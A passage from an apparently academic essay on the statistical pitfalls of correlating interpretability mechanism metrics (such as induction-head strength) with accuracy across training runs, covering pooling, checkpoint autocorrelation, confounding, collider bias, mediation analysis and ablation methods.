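The basic remedy is to report the correlation within each setting alongside the pooled one. If each setting has only a few runs, the researcher can subtract the setting's average metric and average accuracy from each run's values, then correlate the remainders across all runs. Bhattarai and Alhanai did the equivalent with a regression on group labels. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports correlations separately for each training recipe, because a recipe that blends training images shifts both the metrics and the outcome.

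Grouping also changes how many runs there effectively are. With m seeds in each setting, a standard correction divides the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1) × a × b

where a and b are the shares of the variation in metric and accuracy that lie between settings. Suppose a researcher trains five seeds in each of ten settings, and 90% of the variation in both quantities is between settings. The divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.81 = 4.24, so the 50 runs are worth about 12. Accuracy varied little between seeds in Huang and colleagues' experiments, so the number of data settings is probably a better guide to the strength of their evidence than the number of runs.

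The pooled correlation correctly describes the six runs in the example, and someone could use it to guess a network's accuracy without knowing its training data. But it is poor evidence that the mechanism raises accuracy, because the data setting may affect both.

### What happened to generalization measures

Researchers had a similar argument some years ago about generalization measures, numbers meant to predict how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. Most of these measures describe a network's weights or its sensitivity to small changes, not a particular mechanism, but researchers tested them the same way, by training many networks and checking which measures tracked that gap.

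Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and tested 40 measures. The main set varied seven training and design choices, such as depth, width and learning rate, over three values each, with one network for each of the 2,187 combinations. They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that the measure ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order.

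To avoid the problem with pooling, they computed τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one choice, then averaged over the groups and over the seven choices. They illustrated the need for this with a hypothetical measure that reflects a network's depth but is otherwise random. It would score 0.362 when all networks are pooled but only 0.11 when they are grouped. The best real measures still scored well when grouped. One based on sharpness, which is how quickly errors rise when the weights are disturbed, scored 0.484 pooled and 0.516 grouped.

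Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that even a grouped average can hide failures. A measure that always predicts the effect of more training data correctly and the effect of greater depth wrongly may still have a respectable average. They looked at the worst case instead. For each pair of settings that differed in one choice, they trained each setting with ten seeds and counted how often each measure predicted the wrong direction of change. Across 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures was wrong every time for at least one pair of settings.

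They also discarded pairs of settings whose outcomes were too close to tell apart. Of 4,000 comparisons between networks of different widths, only 328 remained. Without that filter, noise in the outcomes would have raised or lowered a measure's score.

Judging a measure by its worst case is a severe standard. One bad pair of settings among thousands is enough for a measure to fail, yet a mechanism could matter in most settings without mattering in all of them. The test is still fair for a claim about what drives performance in general, but the breakdown by type of change is more informative than the overall pass-or-fail result. Most measures handled changes in the amount of training data well, and all of them had trouble with changes in width and depth.

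Later work also uses grouped comparisons and reaches similar conclusions. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested image classifiers on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded pictures. For one architecture, many measures did no better than chance at ranking networks that differed in learning rate, but did much better when the networks differed in weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They also note that their 26 sets of candidate networks overlap and that their intervals don't account for the overlap.

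Zhang and Louis found in *Position* that small changes in training could reverse a measure's trend. The path norm had been among the more successful measures in Jiang and colleagues' study, but changing one optimizer's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 reversed how it responded to wrong labels in the training data. The network's errors followed much the same course at both learning rates. Researchers who correlate a mechanism metric with accuracy under a single set of training choices have not ruled out a similar reversal.

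### Checkpoints of one run

Saving a network at a hundred points in training takes much less compute than training a hundred networks. But each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before, so the checkpoints mostly repeat the same information and are a smaller sample than they appear to be.

The British statistician Udny Yule described the danger in 1926 and called such cases "nonsense-correlations". He had noticed very high correlations between historical series with no plausible connection. According to *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016), Yule rejected any real-world explanation for them, however ingenious.

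In *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, Xie and Zhu (2026) simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, each 2,000 steps long. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a random step. Pearson's r was above 0.5 or below −0.5 in about 40% of the pairs. With 2,000 independent observations, an r of 0.044 would be significant.

Longer walks make false alarms more frequent, because the typical size of r stays the same as points are added while the threshold for significance falls. Standard rank tests raised false alarms about 94% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Xie and Zhu also prove that tests based on shuffling or resampling individual points fail, because they treat the points as independent.

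Training curves usually trend in one direction, which tends to make spurious correlations even more likely than between random walks, since any two quantities that rise throughout training will correlate. Swings in accuracy, like those in Cai and colleagues' networks, only partly guard against this, because random walks also go up and down and can still correlate by chance. How much the swings help depends on how fast they are compared with the gaps between snapshots.

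A rough formula for the number of independent observations in n checkpoints is n(1 − ab) / (1 + ab), where a is the correlation between successive values of the metric and b is the correlation between successive values of accuracy. If both are 0.95, a hundred checkpoints are equivalent to about five independent observations.

*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) took ten checkpoints from one run and scored how sensitive training was to a small disturbance at each. The score correlated at 0.640 with how far disturbed copies of the network drifted apart. That would just pass the significance threshold for ten independent runs, but nearby checkpoints "share history", as the researchers acknowledge. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, correlated with the drift more strongly, at 0.984. With learning rate and step size held constant, the score still had a partial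 correlation of 0.692 with the growth of the disturbance (p = 0.057), but that p-value also treats the ten checkpoints as independent.

Correlating changes between checkpoints instead of levels helps. When Xie and Zhu correlated the steps of their random walks, the correlations correctly shrank toward zero as the sample grew. It also helps to calculate one correlation per run and treat the runs as the sample.

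Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, fine-tuned language models 90 times and tracked how differently individual training examples pulled on the weights. They compared this with the gap between accuracy on training data and on held-out data. The two correlated positively in all 90 runs, but that alone means little, since both tend to grow during training. After they removed a straight-line trend from each curve, the correlation was still positive in 89 runs. It also held for changes from one epoch (a pass through the training data) to the next. The result for changes is more convincing, because two curves that bend in the same way would still correlate after a straight-line trend is removed. The 90 runs cover only three base models and six tasks.

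### Clusters, ceilings and noise

Even with enough independent runs from one setting, r can mislead if accuracy has an unusual distribution, for example when runs either learn a task or don't. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when networks trained on addition with different seeds are tested on longer numbers, the runs at many model sizes cluster at either high or low accuracy, with few in between.

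In that case r mainly measures the difference between the two clusters, and it depends on how many runs fall in each. Suppose the average metric is two standard deviations higher in the good cluster than in the poor one, and accuracy is constant within each cluster. If the runs split evenly, r is 0.71. If only one run in ten succeeds, r is 0.51, although the relationship between metric and success is the same. With ten runs, the 0.51 would depend on a single successful run.

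A scatter plot usually makes the clusters obvious. The researcher can report how many runs are in each cluster, compare the metric between clusters, and calculate r within each one. If the correlation disappears within clusters, the data may still show that successful runs have the mechanism and unsuccessful ones lack it, but they don't support the claim that more of the mechanism makes a network more accurate.

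Ceilings have the opposite effect and hide a relationship, as happened with context-label accuracy in Huang and colleagues' second stage. A correlation of 0.80 over a wide range of the metric falls to about 0.55 when the metric's spread is halved and to 0.32 when it is quartered. The eight models in the Saldaña Ulloa comparison had top induction scores between 0.869 and 0.978, so a weak correlation was likely even if induction heads matter a great deal.

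Researchers sometimes create a narrow range by discarding runs. Nakai and colleagues kept only networks that had almost perfectly fitted their training data, and noted that this restricted one of the measures they were comparing. Some of their comparisons changed when they removed the restriction. To avoid a ceiling, researchers can use a harder test or a finer measure of performance, such as the probability the network gives to the right answer.

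Measurement noise also lowers r. The expected correlation is roughly

observed r = true r × √(reliability of metric × reliability of accuracy)

where reliability is the share of the variation between runs that is real. Take runs that answer about 80% of questions correctly and whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of two percentage points. On a test of 500 questions, chance alone adds a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and the reliability of accuracy is only 0.56. A true correlation of 0.80 would appear as 0.60 even with a perfect metric.

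Researchers can estimate a metric's reliability by computing it twice for each run, on different random strings, and correlating the two sets of scores across runs. Using more strings and longer tests reduces the noise. Running more seeds narrows the interval around r but does not remove the bias caused by this noise.

Noise can also weaken correlations within groups. Jiang and colleagues created a near-perfect measure by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the true outcome. It scored 0.714 over all networks but 0.487 in the grouped analysis, because networks in the same group differ less, so noise more easily changes their order. A correlation that shrinks within groups is therefore not necessarily an artifact of pooling. Noise is a much less likely explanation when a correlation drops to zero, as intrinsic dimension's did, especially when another metric in the same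 data stays at 0.92.

### Choosing the best of many heads

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes ten copies of a language model with 128 attention heads, using a different seed for each, so that each head has a counterpart in every copy. The researcher then correlates each head's score with accuracy across the copies. If the scores are unrelated to accuracy and independent of one another, about six of the 128 correlations will still be significant at the 5% level by chance. The strongest will typically be about 0.80 in size, which would look impressive if the researcher reported only that head.

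Networks trained from scratch have no such counterparts, since the seventh head in one run may have the same function as the second in another. The researcher then chooses a layer, a metric and a way of combining heads. Four metrics, two layers and three ways of combining heads (highest score, average score, and number of heads above a threshold) give 24 possible correlations. If these were independent and all the true correlations were zero, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would be 71%.

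*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) shows how a single plot can mislead, although its correlations compare heads within a model rather than training runs. The paper tests the hypothesis that induction heads make models worse at predicting human reading behavior. In one small Pythia model, on one set of texts, heads with high prefix-matching scores did the most damage, as expected. The paper then extends the comparison to 200 scatter plots, covering five models, five checkpoints, four sets of texts and two kinds of head score. For prefix matching, the correlation was generally positive in Pythia models but negative in GPT-2 models.

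The cleanest protection is to decide how to choose heads before looking at accuracy. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses a fixed rule that does not depend on task performance. The rule ranks heads by their induction scores on repeated random strings and cuts the list where the scores level off. It normally excludes heads that score below 0.1 and always includes those above 0.3.

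If a search is unavoidable, the researcher can choose the metric using half of the runs and calculate r on the other half. They can also use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of correlations. With 128 heads and ten runs, r would then have to reach 0.90. A less crude method is to shuffle the accuracies among runs, repeat the entire search on the shuffled data, and record the best correlation each time. The best correlation in the real data should exceed at least 95% of those from the shuffled data. This works because the runs, unlike checkpoints, are independent, provided the researcher shuffles only within a data setting.

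Using each network's highest-scoring head, whatever its position, avoids choosing by accuracy but introduces another bias. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and the excess tends to grow with the number of heads. Larger models usually have more heads and perform better, so this bias could produce a correlation between the score and performance across models of different sizes.

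### Metrics that already contain the answer

Two metrics can correlate because both are calculated from the same quantity. For example, if a, b and c are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then a − b and a − c have a correlation of exactly 0.5, because a contributes half the variance of each.

Saldaña Ulloa tested whether language models "read" and "write" with the same machinery. The reading score was the log-probability of the correct word minus that of a competitor, and the writing score was the log-probability of the correct word minus that of the model's top choice. When components were ablated one at a time, damage to one score correlated with damage to the other, with rank correlations between 0.22 and 0.48 in three models. But both scores include the log-probability of the correct word, and changes in that term accounted for 96% of the variation in writing damage and 57% in reading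 damage. Removing the term algebraically left a correlation of 0.13, and removing it by regression left a correlation indistinguishable from chance. Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the result.

Induction strength also overlaps with accuracy, because its formula refers to the correct label. A high correlation may confirm only that the network answers by copying from the positions it attends to. It does not show why some runs learned to attend to the right positions.

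This overlap does not explain the correlation that Huang and colleagues reported between previous-token strength and accuracy, because previous-token strength is measured without reference to the correct label. Label attention includes attention to both right and wrong labels. Once induction strength is held constant, the remaining variation in label attention is mostly in attention to wrong labels, so it is unsurprising that it does not predict accuracy. The partial correlation of −0.07 is therefore partly a consequence of how the two metrics are defined, and is weaker evidence about mechanisms than it first appears.

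Measuring the metric on separate prompts removes any noise that the two measurements share, but not the overlap in their definitions. Removing that overlap requires measuring the metric on a different kind of input, such as the random strings used for the prefix-matching score. A head may behave differently on random strings than on the task, though, so a low correlation could mean either that the mechanism is unimportant or that the strings were a poor test of it.

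## How a common cause can produce, hide or reverse a correlation

Suppose a researcher has enough independent runs, a metric that doesn't use the correct answer, and a correlation of 0.64 that reappears in new runs. The correlation is then probably not due to chance. The mechanism may well raise accuracy, but the seed and the data could also produce the correlation, because they affect the whole course of training, which produces both the mechanism and the accuracy.

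In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each cause to each of its direct effects. Here, arrows run from the seed and the data to the course of training, and from there to both the mechanism metric, M, and accuracy, A. Concluding that the mechanism improves performance means adding an arrow from M to A. Without that arrow, M and A would still correlate, because both depend on the course of training.

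Jiang and colleagues described the same two possibilities for generalization measures. A training choice may change the measure, which then changes how well the network generalizes, or it may change both separately. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, seems to change both separately. It usually helps networks generalize, and it may also enlarge their weights, although theory associates large weights with poor generalization. Networks with larger weights tended to generalize worse when the networks differed in batch size, as expected (τ = 0.24), but better when they differed in dropout (τ = −0.52).

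### A mechanism that does nothing

A small model shows how far this can go. Let T be overall training progress, meaning how much a run has learned of everything that helps with the task. Then let

M = 0.8T + e

A = 0.8T + cM + u

T has a variance of 1, and e and u are independent influences, each with a variance of 0.36. All quantities are in standardized units, so A is not a percentage. The causal effect c is how much accuracy would change if someone raised M by one unit without changing T or u.

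If c = 0, the mechanism has no effect, so removing it would not change accuracy. M and A each have variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and their covariance is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so r = 0.64. The metric still accounts for 41% of the variation in accuracy.

If c = −0.3, the mechanism does harm. The covariance falls to 0.34 and the variance of accuracy to 0.706, which gives

r = 0.34 / √0.706 ≈ 0.40

A researcher would see a moderate positive correlation even though the mechanism makes every network worse. Something like this may explain why the attention patterns predict a rule they seem to suppress. For any c, r = (0.64 + c) / √(1 + 1.28c + c²).

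| c | Effect of the mechanism | r | r with T held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Helps | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| 0 | None | 0.64 | 0 |
| −0.3 | Harms | 0.40 | −0.29 |
| −0.64 | Harms | 0 | −0.54 |
| −0.9 | Harms | −0.32 | −0.67 |

A common cause can also make a helpful mechanism look useless or harmful if it pushes M and A in opposite directions. For example, harder training data might force networks to develop the mechanism while making them less accurate. In the model, 0.8T becomes −0.8T in the equation for M. A mechanism with c = 0.3 then has a correlation of −0.40 with accuracy, and one with c = 0.64 has a correlation of zero. The same problem is familiar in medicine, where an effective drug can look harmful because the sickest patients often get the most of it.

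### Holding training progress fixed

The last column of the table gives the partial correlation between M and A with T held fixed. Among runs with equal progress, M varies only because of e, and A varies only because of ce + u. The partial correlation is c / √(1 + c²), which always has the same sign as c.

Unfortunately, no single number captures training progress. Researchers can use the final training loss (a measure of prediction error) or the number of steps a run took to reach a given loss, but each reflects only part of what a network has learned. Suppose that a share q of the variation in their measure of progress is real and the rest is noise. With c = 0, the partial correlation is

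0.64(1 − q) / (1 − 0.64q)

The partial correlation is 0.26 when q = 0.8 and 0.47 when q = 0.5, although the correct value is zero. For the harmful mechanism with c = −0.3, the partial correlation is about zero when q = 0.76 and positive, at 0.19, when q = 0.5. Training more networks doesn't correct this error. With about 60 runs, the false correlation of 0.26 becomes statistically significant, and *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* warns that larger samples make such errors easier to mistake for findings.

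*Dangers of residual confounding* gives a social science example in which each pair of variables among cognitive ability, socioeconomic background and education remained positively associated after adjustment for the third. According to the paper, imperfect measurement of the third variable is a more likely explanation for these associations than discrimination.

Training loss has another drawback as a stand-in for T, because the mechanism itself may lower it. If two runs have the same loss, the one with the stronger mechanism is probably worse in some other respect. Holding loss fixed can therefore hide the mechanism's benefit or even make the mechanism look harmful.

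Another approach is to hold fixed the training choices that might be common causes. Jiang and colleagues took pairs of networks and calculated how much knowing which network has the higher value of a measure helps in guessing which one generalizes worse. They repeated the calculation with up to two of their seven training choices already known, and kept the lowest score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure based on sharpness scored 0.054, compared with 0.0001 for a random measure and 0.16 for the true outcome with a little noise added. A measure based on the largest stretching factor of each layer scored at least 0.20 when any single choice other than depth was known, but only 0.08 when depth was known, so most of its information about generalization was evidently information about depth.

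Dziugaite and colleagues objected that holding two choices fixed is not enough if three or more act as common causes. Holding all seven fixed doesn't work either, because the main set had only one network for each combination of choices. No variation would be left, so every measure would score zero, even a true cause. Training several seeds for each combination would restore some variation, but only from the seeds.

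### Why random seeds do not settle the matter

Comparing random seeds is a randomized experiment, but it randomizes the seed and not the mechanism. A seed can fix more than the initial weights and the order of the data. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which concerns agents that learn by trial and error, it also sets the agents' random choices of action during training. In the model above, T, e and u all depend on the seed. Drawing seeds at random gives a fair sample of the networks that a training procedure produces, but T still influences both M and A, so r is still 0.64 when c = 0.

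Social scientists study this problem using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) discusses an experiment that randomly assigned 136 students to watch one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The experimenters wanted to know whether the public-order report reduced tolerance of the Klan by making students care more about order.

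The experimenters could randomize the reports but not the students' attitudes. Conservative students might care more about public order and, in some cases, have more sympathy for the Klan. That would create a positive link between concern for order and tolerance of the Klan, which could hide the negative effect they were looking for. In an experiment on training runs, the data setting corresponds to the report, the seed to the student, the metric to the attitude, and accuracy to tolerance.

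To estimate how much of the effect passes through the intermediate variable, Imai and colleagues rely on an assumption called sequential ignorability, which has two parts:

1. The treatment is as good as random, given what the researcher knew about each subject beforehand.
2. Among subjects with the same treatment and the same known background, the intermediate variable is as good as random too.

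Randomly assigning data settings to seeds satisfies the first part of the assumption but does not guarantee the second. Imai and colleagues point out that researchers cannot test the assumption directly, even in a randomized experiment. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) adds that no experiment, even a randomized one, can enforce the second part.

Side effects of the treatment can also confound the relationship between the induction circuit and accuracy. For instance, richer data may reduce memorization, which could in turn affect both. According to Imai and colleagues, measuring memorization in every run would not separate these effects without an additional assumption.

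One response to a possible common cause is to manipulate the mechanism directly. Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, call experiments "a step in the right direction" but argue that some threats remain. *Learning about Causal Mechanisms* (2011) states that randomizing both the treatment and the intermediate variable still cannot identify a mechanism.

Suppose that in half of all networks, richer data strengthens the mechanism, but the mechanism doesn't affect accuracy. In the other half, the mechanism improves accuracy, but richer data doesn't strengthen it. One experiment would find that richer data strengthens the mechanism on average, and another would find that strengthening the mechanism improves accuracy on average. Yet richer data wouldn't improve accuracy through the mechanism in any network. The second experiment would still validly estimate the mechanism's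 average effect, so this problem affects claims about why the data helped more than claims about whether the mechanism matters.

Imai and colleagues recommend calculating how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to overturn a result. This is easy for a plain correlation, because a single common cause can explain all of r if its correlations with M and A multiply to r. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 for previous-token strength. To explain all of it, a common cause equally correlated with both variables would need a correlation of about 0.85 with each. A minor influence would be too weak, but the number of classes in the training data or overall training progress could plausibly be that strongly correlated with both.

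### Seeds and data changes as instruments

Researchers can sometimes estimate a mechanism's effect on accuracy without controlling the mechanism, by using a variable called an instrument. Epidemiologists use genetic variants as instruments, and *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* lists the requirements. For training runs, the instrument must be associated with the mechanism, must not affect accuracy by any other route, and must not be associated with any common cause of the mechanism and accuracy.

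Suppose a change in the data affects accuracy only through the mechanism. If it raises the average metric by 0.2 and average accuracy by 0.04, the effect of the mechanism is 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2, so raising the metric by 0.1 would add two percentage points of accuracy. But if three of the four percentage points came from reduced memorization, the true effect would be only 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05. The error is larger when the change barely affects the mechanism, because the calculation divides those three points by a smaller number.

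A useful instrument would therefore have to act very selectively on one mechanism. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) identifies a promising candidate in burstiness, the number of times the relevant pair appears in the prompt. The paper studies small transformers without MLP layers on a task like "A 0 B 1 A". It proves that when a prompt contains many irrelevant pairs, the induction circuit's gradient is roughly proportional to burstiness. The gradient determines how training changes each weight, so showing the relevant pair twice instead of once roughly doubles the training signal for the circuit. However, repeating a pair would also help any other circuit that takes its answer from the prompt, such as one that simply repeats the most common label.

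A researcher can change a single initial weight, so intervening on initial weights might seem more precise. Musat and colleagues came close to this in several thousand runs of a transformer with three layers and one head per layer. An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, so three circuits could solve the task, using layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. They varied the initial strength of two connections, set all the others to zero, and trained only the seven connections that make up the three circuits. After training, they kept one circuit at a time to find out which one the model had learned.

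The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to win when its own connection started out strong. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a strong connection in the circuit in layers 1 and 2. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both its own connection and one from the circuit in layers 2 and 3 to start out strong.

Musat and colleagues suggest that the two circuits that use layer 1 cooperate because they share a previous-token head, while the circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both. Boosting the circuit in layers 2 and 3 can hold back the one in layers 1 and 3, so the network ends up with the one in layers 1 and 2. Initialization can therefore determine which circuit a network ends up with, but changing one circuit's starting weights also affects the other circuits. If those circuits also affect accuracy, the change is not a valid instrument for estimating a single circuit's effect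 on accuracy.

*Mediation Analysis Without Sequential Ignorability* (Small, 2011) examines a way to allow for routes from treatment to outcome that bypass the intermediate variable. The method relies on the treatment changing the intermediate variable more in some subjects than in others. Suppose richer data raises the metric by 0.3 and accuracy by 0.08 for one kind of starting point, and raises them by 0.1 and 0.04 for another. If the other routes add the same amount to accuracy in both groups, they cancel in the comparison, and the effect of the mechanism is (0.08 − 0.04) / (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.2 per unit of the metric. The other routes then add 0.02 in each group.

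The method also assumes that the mechanism has the same effect in both groups. Both assumptions are questionable for neural networks, because a starting point that makes one circuit more responsive to the data may well make other circuits more responsive too. Small shows how to check how much the answer changes if the assumptions fail.

### When accuracy shapes the mechanism

Accuracy can also affect the mechanism. A network's accuracy partway through training can affect what it learns next, although its final accuracy cannot affect a mechanism that formed earlier. Training corrects errors, so once a network can answer a question by one method, that question provides little gradient for learning another.

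Musat and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for memorization and induction. Some tokens in their data are common and usually have the same partner, so a network can memorize the pair. Others are rare and never come back, which makes memorization useless. Let f be the share of rare tokens and v the share of cases in which a common token has an unusual partner. Once the network has thoroughly memorized the usual pairs, the gradient for the induction circuit shrinks to about

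f + (1 − f)v

of its former size, provided the vocabulary is large. If both shares are 10%, this is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the induction circuit gets less than a fifth of the gradient it would otherwise receive. Memorization emerged first in their networks, and the induction circuit took longer to form as a result.

If we stopped a set of such runs at the same step and measured accuracy on common pairs, the runs that memorized fastest could have the highest accuracy and the weakest induction circuits. The correlation between induction strength and accuracy would then be negative because successful memorization slowed the growth of induction, not because induction made the networks less accurate.

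### Keeping only the runs that converged

Researchers often discard runs that fail to train properly. Jiang and colleagues had to exclude networks that did not reach a set training loss, because differences in loss would otherwise have predicted generalization. But if the mechanism and some other factor both help a run succeed, excluding failed runs can create a correlation between the two among the runs that remain.

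Epidemiologists call this collider bias, because two causal arrows collide in one variable. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* illustrates it with an ear, nose and throat clinic. Even if ear and throat infections are unrelated in the general population, a clinic patient without an ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection, because something must have brought the patient there.

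Suppose half of all training runs have a strong mechanism and half, independently, have lucky initial weights. A run converges if it has at least one of these advantages, and only converged runs are published. A third of the published runs then have both advantages, a third have only the mechanism, and a third have only the lucky weights. Among these runs, the two advantages have a correlation of −0.5. If accuracy on new data depends only on the lucky weights, the mechanism will correlate negatively with accuracy in the published data even though it has no effect on accuracy.

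The size of the bias depends on how many runs the researcher discards. If two independent, normally distributed advantages contribute equally to convergence, removing the worst 5% of runs gives them a correlation of about −0.11, and removing the worst half gives about −0.47. Jiang and colleagues discarded fewer than 5%, so the effect on their results was probably small. More generally, *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) disputes the common assumption that selection has little influence on associations.

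Selecting only surviving runs can also invalidate an instrument. Even if the researcher assigned seeds or data settings at random, the surviving runs are not a random sample, so the instrument may be associated with other factors that helped them survive. The safest course is to report every run, including failures, and to show whether the correlation changes when the failures are left out.

### Necessary mechanisms that do not correlate

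A correlation near zero can be as misleading as a high one. Something the task requires cannot correlate with accuracy if every run has it to the same degree, as with context-label accuracy in Huang and colleagues' second stage.

Musat and colleagues tested the three steps of the induction circuit in a two-layer network. The full network answered 77% of in-context questions correctly. Accuracy was 75% when they kept only the parts for these three steps, but at most 5% when they kept only the parts for any two, so all three steps were necessary. Yet across many runs that had all learned the steps equally well, the correlation between accuracy and a measure of any one step would be close to zero.

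The competing circuits in the three-layer networks create a similar problem. Suppose one run solves the task with an induction head in layer 2 and another with one in layer 3. A metric for layer 2 would differ greatly between them even though their accuracy is the same, so the metric would appear irrelevant, but the first network depends on its layer 2 head.

### A mechanism that forms without success

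A mechanism can also form in most runs and still not be enough for the task. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to classify the sum of five whole numbers as odd or even. In some of the training data, the largest number is odd when the sum is odd and even when the sum is even, so a network can get the answer from that number alone. A network that learns this shortcut gets every question wrong on a test where the largest number is odd whenever the sum is even, and even whenever the sum is odd. Chou and Hoang counted a run as generalizing if it scored 100% on that test in any evaluation.

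They also looked for "robust" heads, which contribute to correct answers both when the shortcut works and when it fails. A head qualified if ablating it lowered accuracy in both situations and copying its output from one situation to the other transferred performance.

The experiment covered 12 combinations of layers, heads and training data, with 30 seeds for each. The results for four of these combinations show how much formation and success can differ. The "shortcut ratio" is the share of training examples in which the shortcut gives the right answer.

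| Layers | Heads per layer | Shortcut ratio | Runs that formed a robust head | Runs that generalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 9 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 23 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 14 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

Nine of the 30 one-layer networks formed a robust head, but only one of the 30 generalized. If that run was among the nine, the correlation between forming a head and generalizing is 0.28, too low to be significant with 30 runs. The two-layer networks with a ratio of 0.5 are a stronger example, since 23 runs formed a robust head and none generalized. With a ratio of 0.9, every run formed a robust head, so forming one cannot explain why 23 runs generalized and seven did not.

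Across all 12 combinations, however, the correlation between the number of runs that formed a robust head and the number that generalized is about 0.72. Some of this correlation follows from the definition of a robust head. Ablating a head cannot lower accuracy on questions that the network always gets wrong, so a network that relies entirely on the shortcut cannot contain a robust head.

The shortcut is a real example of a common cause hiding a relationship. A network that uses it attends mostly to the largest number. Chou and Hoang measured this attention at the end of training, on one example sequence. In two-layer, two-head networks with a ratio of 0.9, it averaged 0.22 in runs that generalized and 0.62 in the rest. The correlation between this attention and generalizing, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, is about −0.74. For a ratio of 0.7, it is about −0.83.

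The correlation shrinks to −0.22 when runs from all three ratios are combined, and becomes slightly positive, at 0.10, when only the 0.5 and 0.9 runs are included. This happens because the runs with a ratio of 0.5 had little attention to the largest number (0.08 on average) and no success on the test. The training data in those runs kept both the shortcut and generalization from developing.

Chou and Hoang suggest that the shortcut may even help networks generalize. When it works for 90% of the training examples, the network soon gets those examples right, and they provide almost no gradient. The remaining 10% then dominate training and push the network toward the true rule. If so, a mechanism that gives wrong answers on the test would help the network learn the one that gives right answers. Chou and Hoang acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and leave direct causal interventions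 to future work.

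## The case for testing mechanisms in the trained network

A common cause can produce almost any correlation between a mechanism and accuracy. Removing the mechanism from a trained network avoids this problem because the other effects of the seed and the data stay in place. Many researchers therefore hold that a causal claim requires an intervention on the trained network, no matter how many runs the correlation is based on.

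### What evidence at each level supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument using the three levels of Pearl's causal ladder. Its main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does activity in this layer go with refusal? | Refusal is predictable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
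| Intervention | Does changing the activity change refusal? | It does, under the conditions tested | This is the only refusal mechanism, or it will hold up against new attacks |
| Counterfactual | For one harmful request that the model obeyed, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have worked on this request | The change would work on other requests |

Even a large amount of evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. An earlier layer may influence both the activity and the refusal, just as a common cause may produce a correlation across training runs.

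In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. They judged the strength of each claim partly by its verb, and a verb like "encodes" may be a convention of the field, so the figure is a better measure of wording than of wrong results.

Networks have an advantage over most subjects of causal research. A researcher can run the same network on the same prompt with and without an attention head, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. Joshi and colleagues still place necessity at the counterfactual level. Later layers may react to the head's absence, so whether the head counts as necessary depends on what the researcher holds fixed when removing it.

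### Ways of removing a component

Suppose an induction head adds 5 to the network's score for the label 0 on the prompt "A 0 B 1 A", and adds 3 on average over many prompts. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, which removes all 5. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, which removes only 2, the part that depends on this prompt. Resample ablation replaces the output with the head's output from another prompt. If the head added 1 there, this removes 4. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) therefore treats the three methods as different doses of one treatment.

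If later layers have come to rely on the constant 3, zero ablation can do damage unrelated to finding the right label. Mean ablation avoids this. Resample ablation uses an output that the head really produces, but the result depends on which prompt that output came from, so researchers usually average over several prompts.

Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the network on the original prompt and on an altered one that lacks the crucial information, such as "C 0 B 1 A", where the final A has no earlier match. They then copy a component's output from one run into the other. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the two directions:

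- Noising puts the output from the altered prompt into the original run. If the network stops answering 0, it needed what the component was carrying.
- Denoising puts the original output into the altered run. If the answer 0 returns, the component's output is sufficient to restore it.

A researcher can also keep one component and remove the others that could do the same job, as Singh and colleagues did with their strongest induction head. This shows what the component can do alone, but the intact network might still get its answer mostly from other components.

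All these methods address the question of use, in slightly different senses. They offer very little on the question of amount, since they usually compare the normal output with one substitute, in a network whose other parts developed alongside the original. They cannot answer the question of formation.

### Why random controls matter

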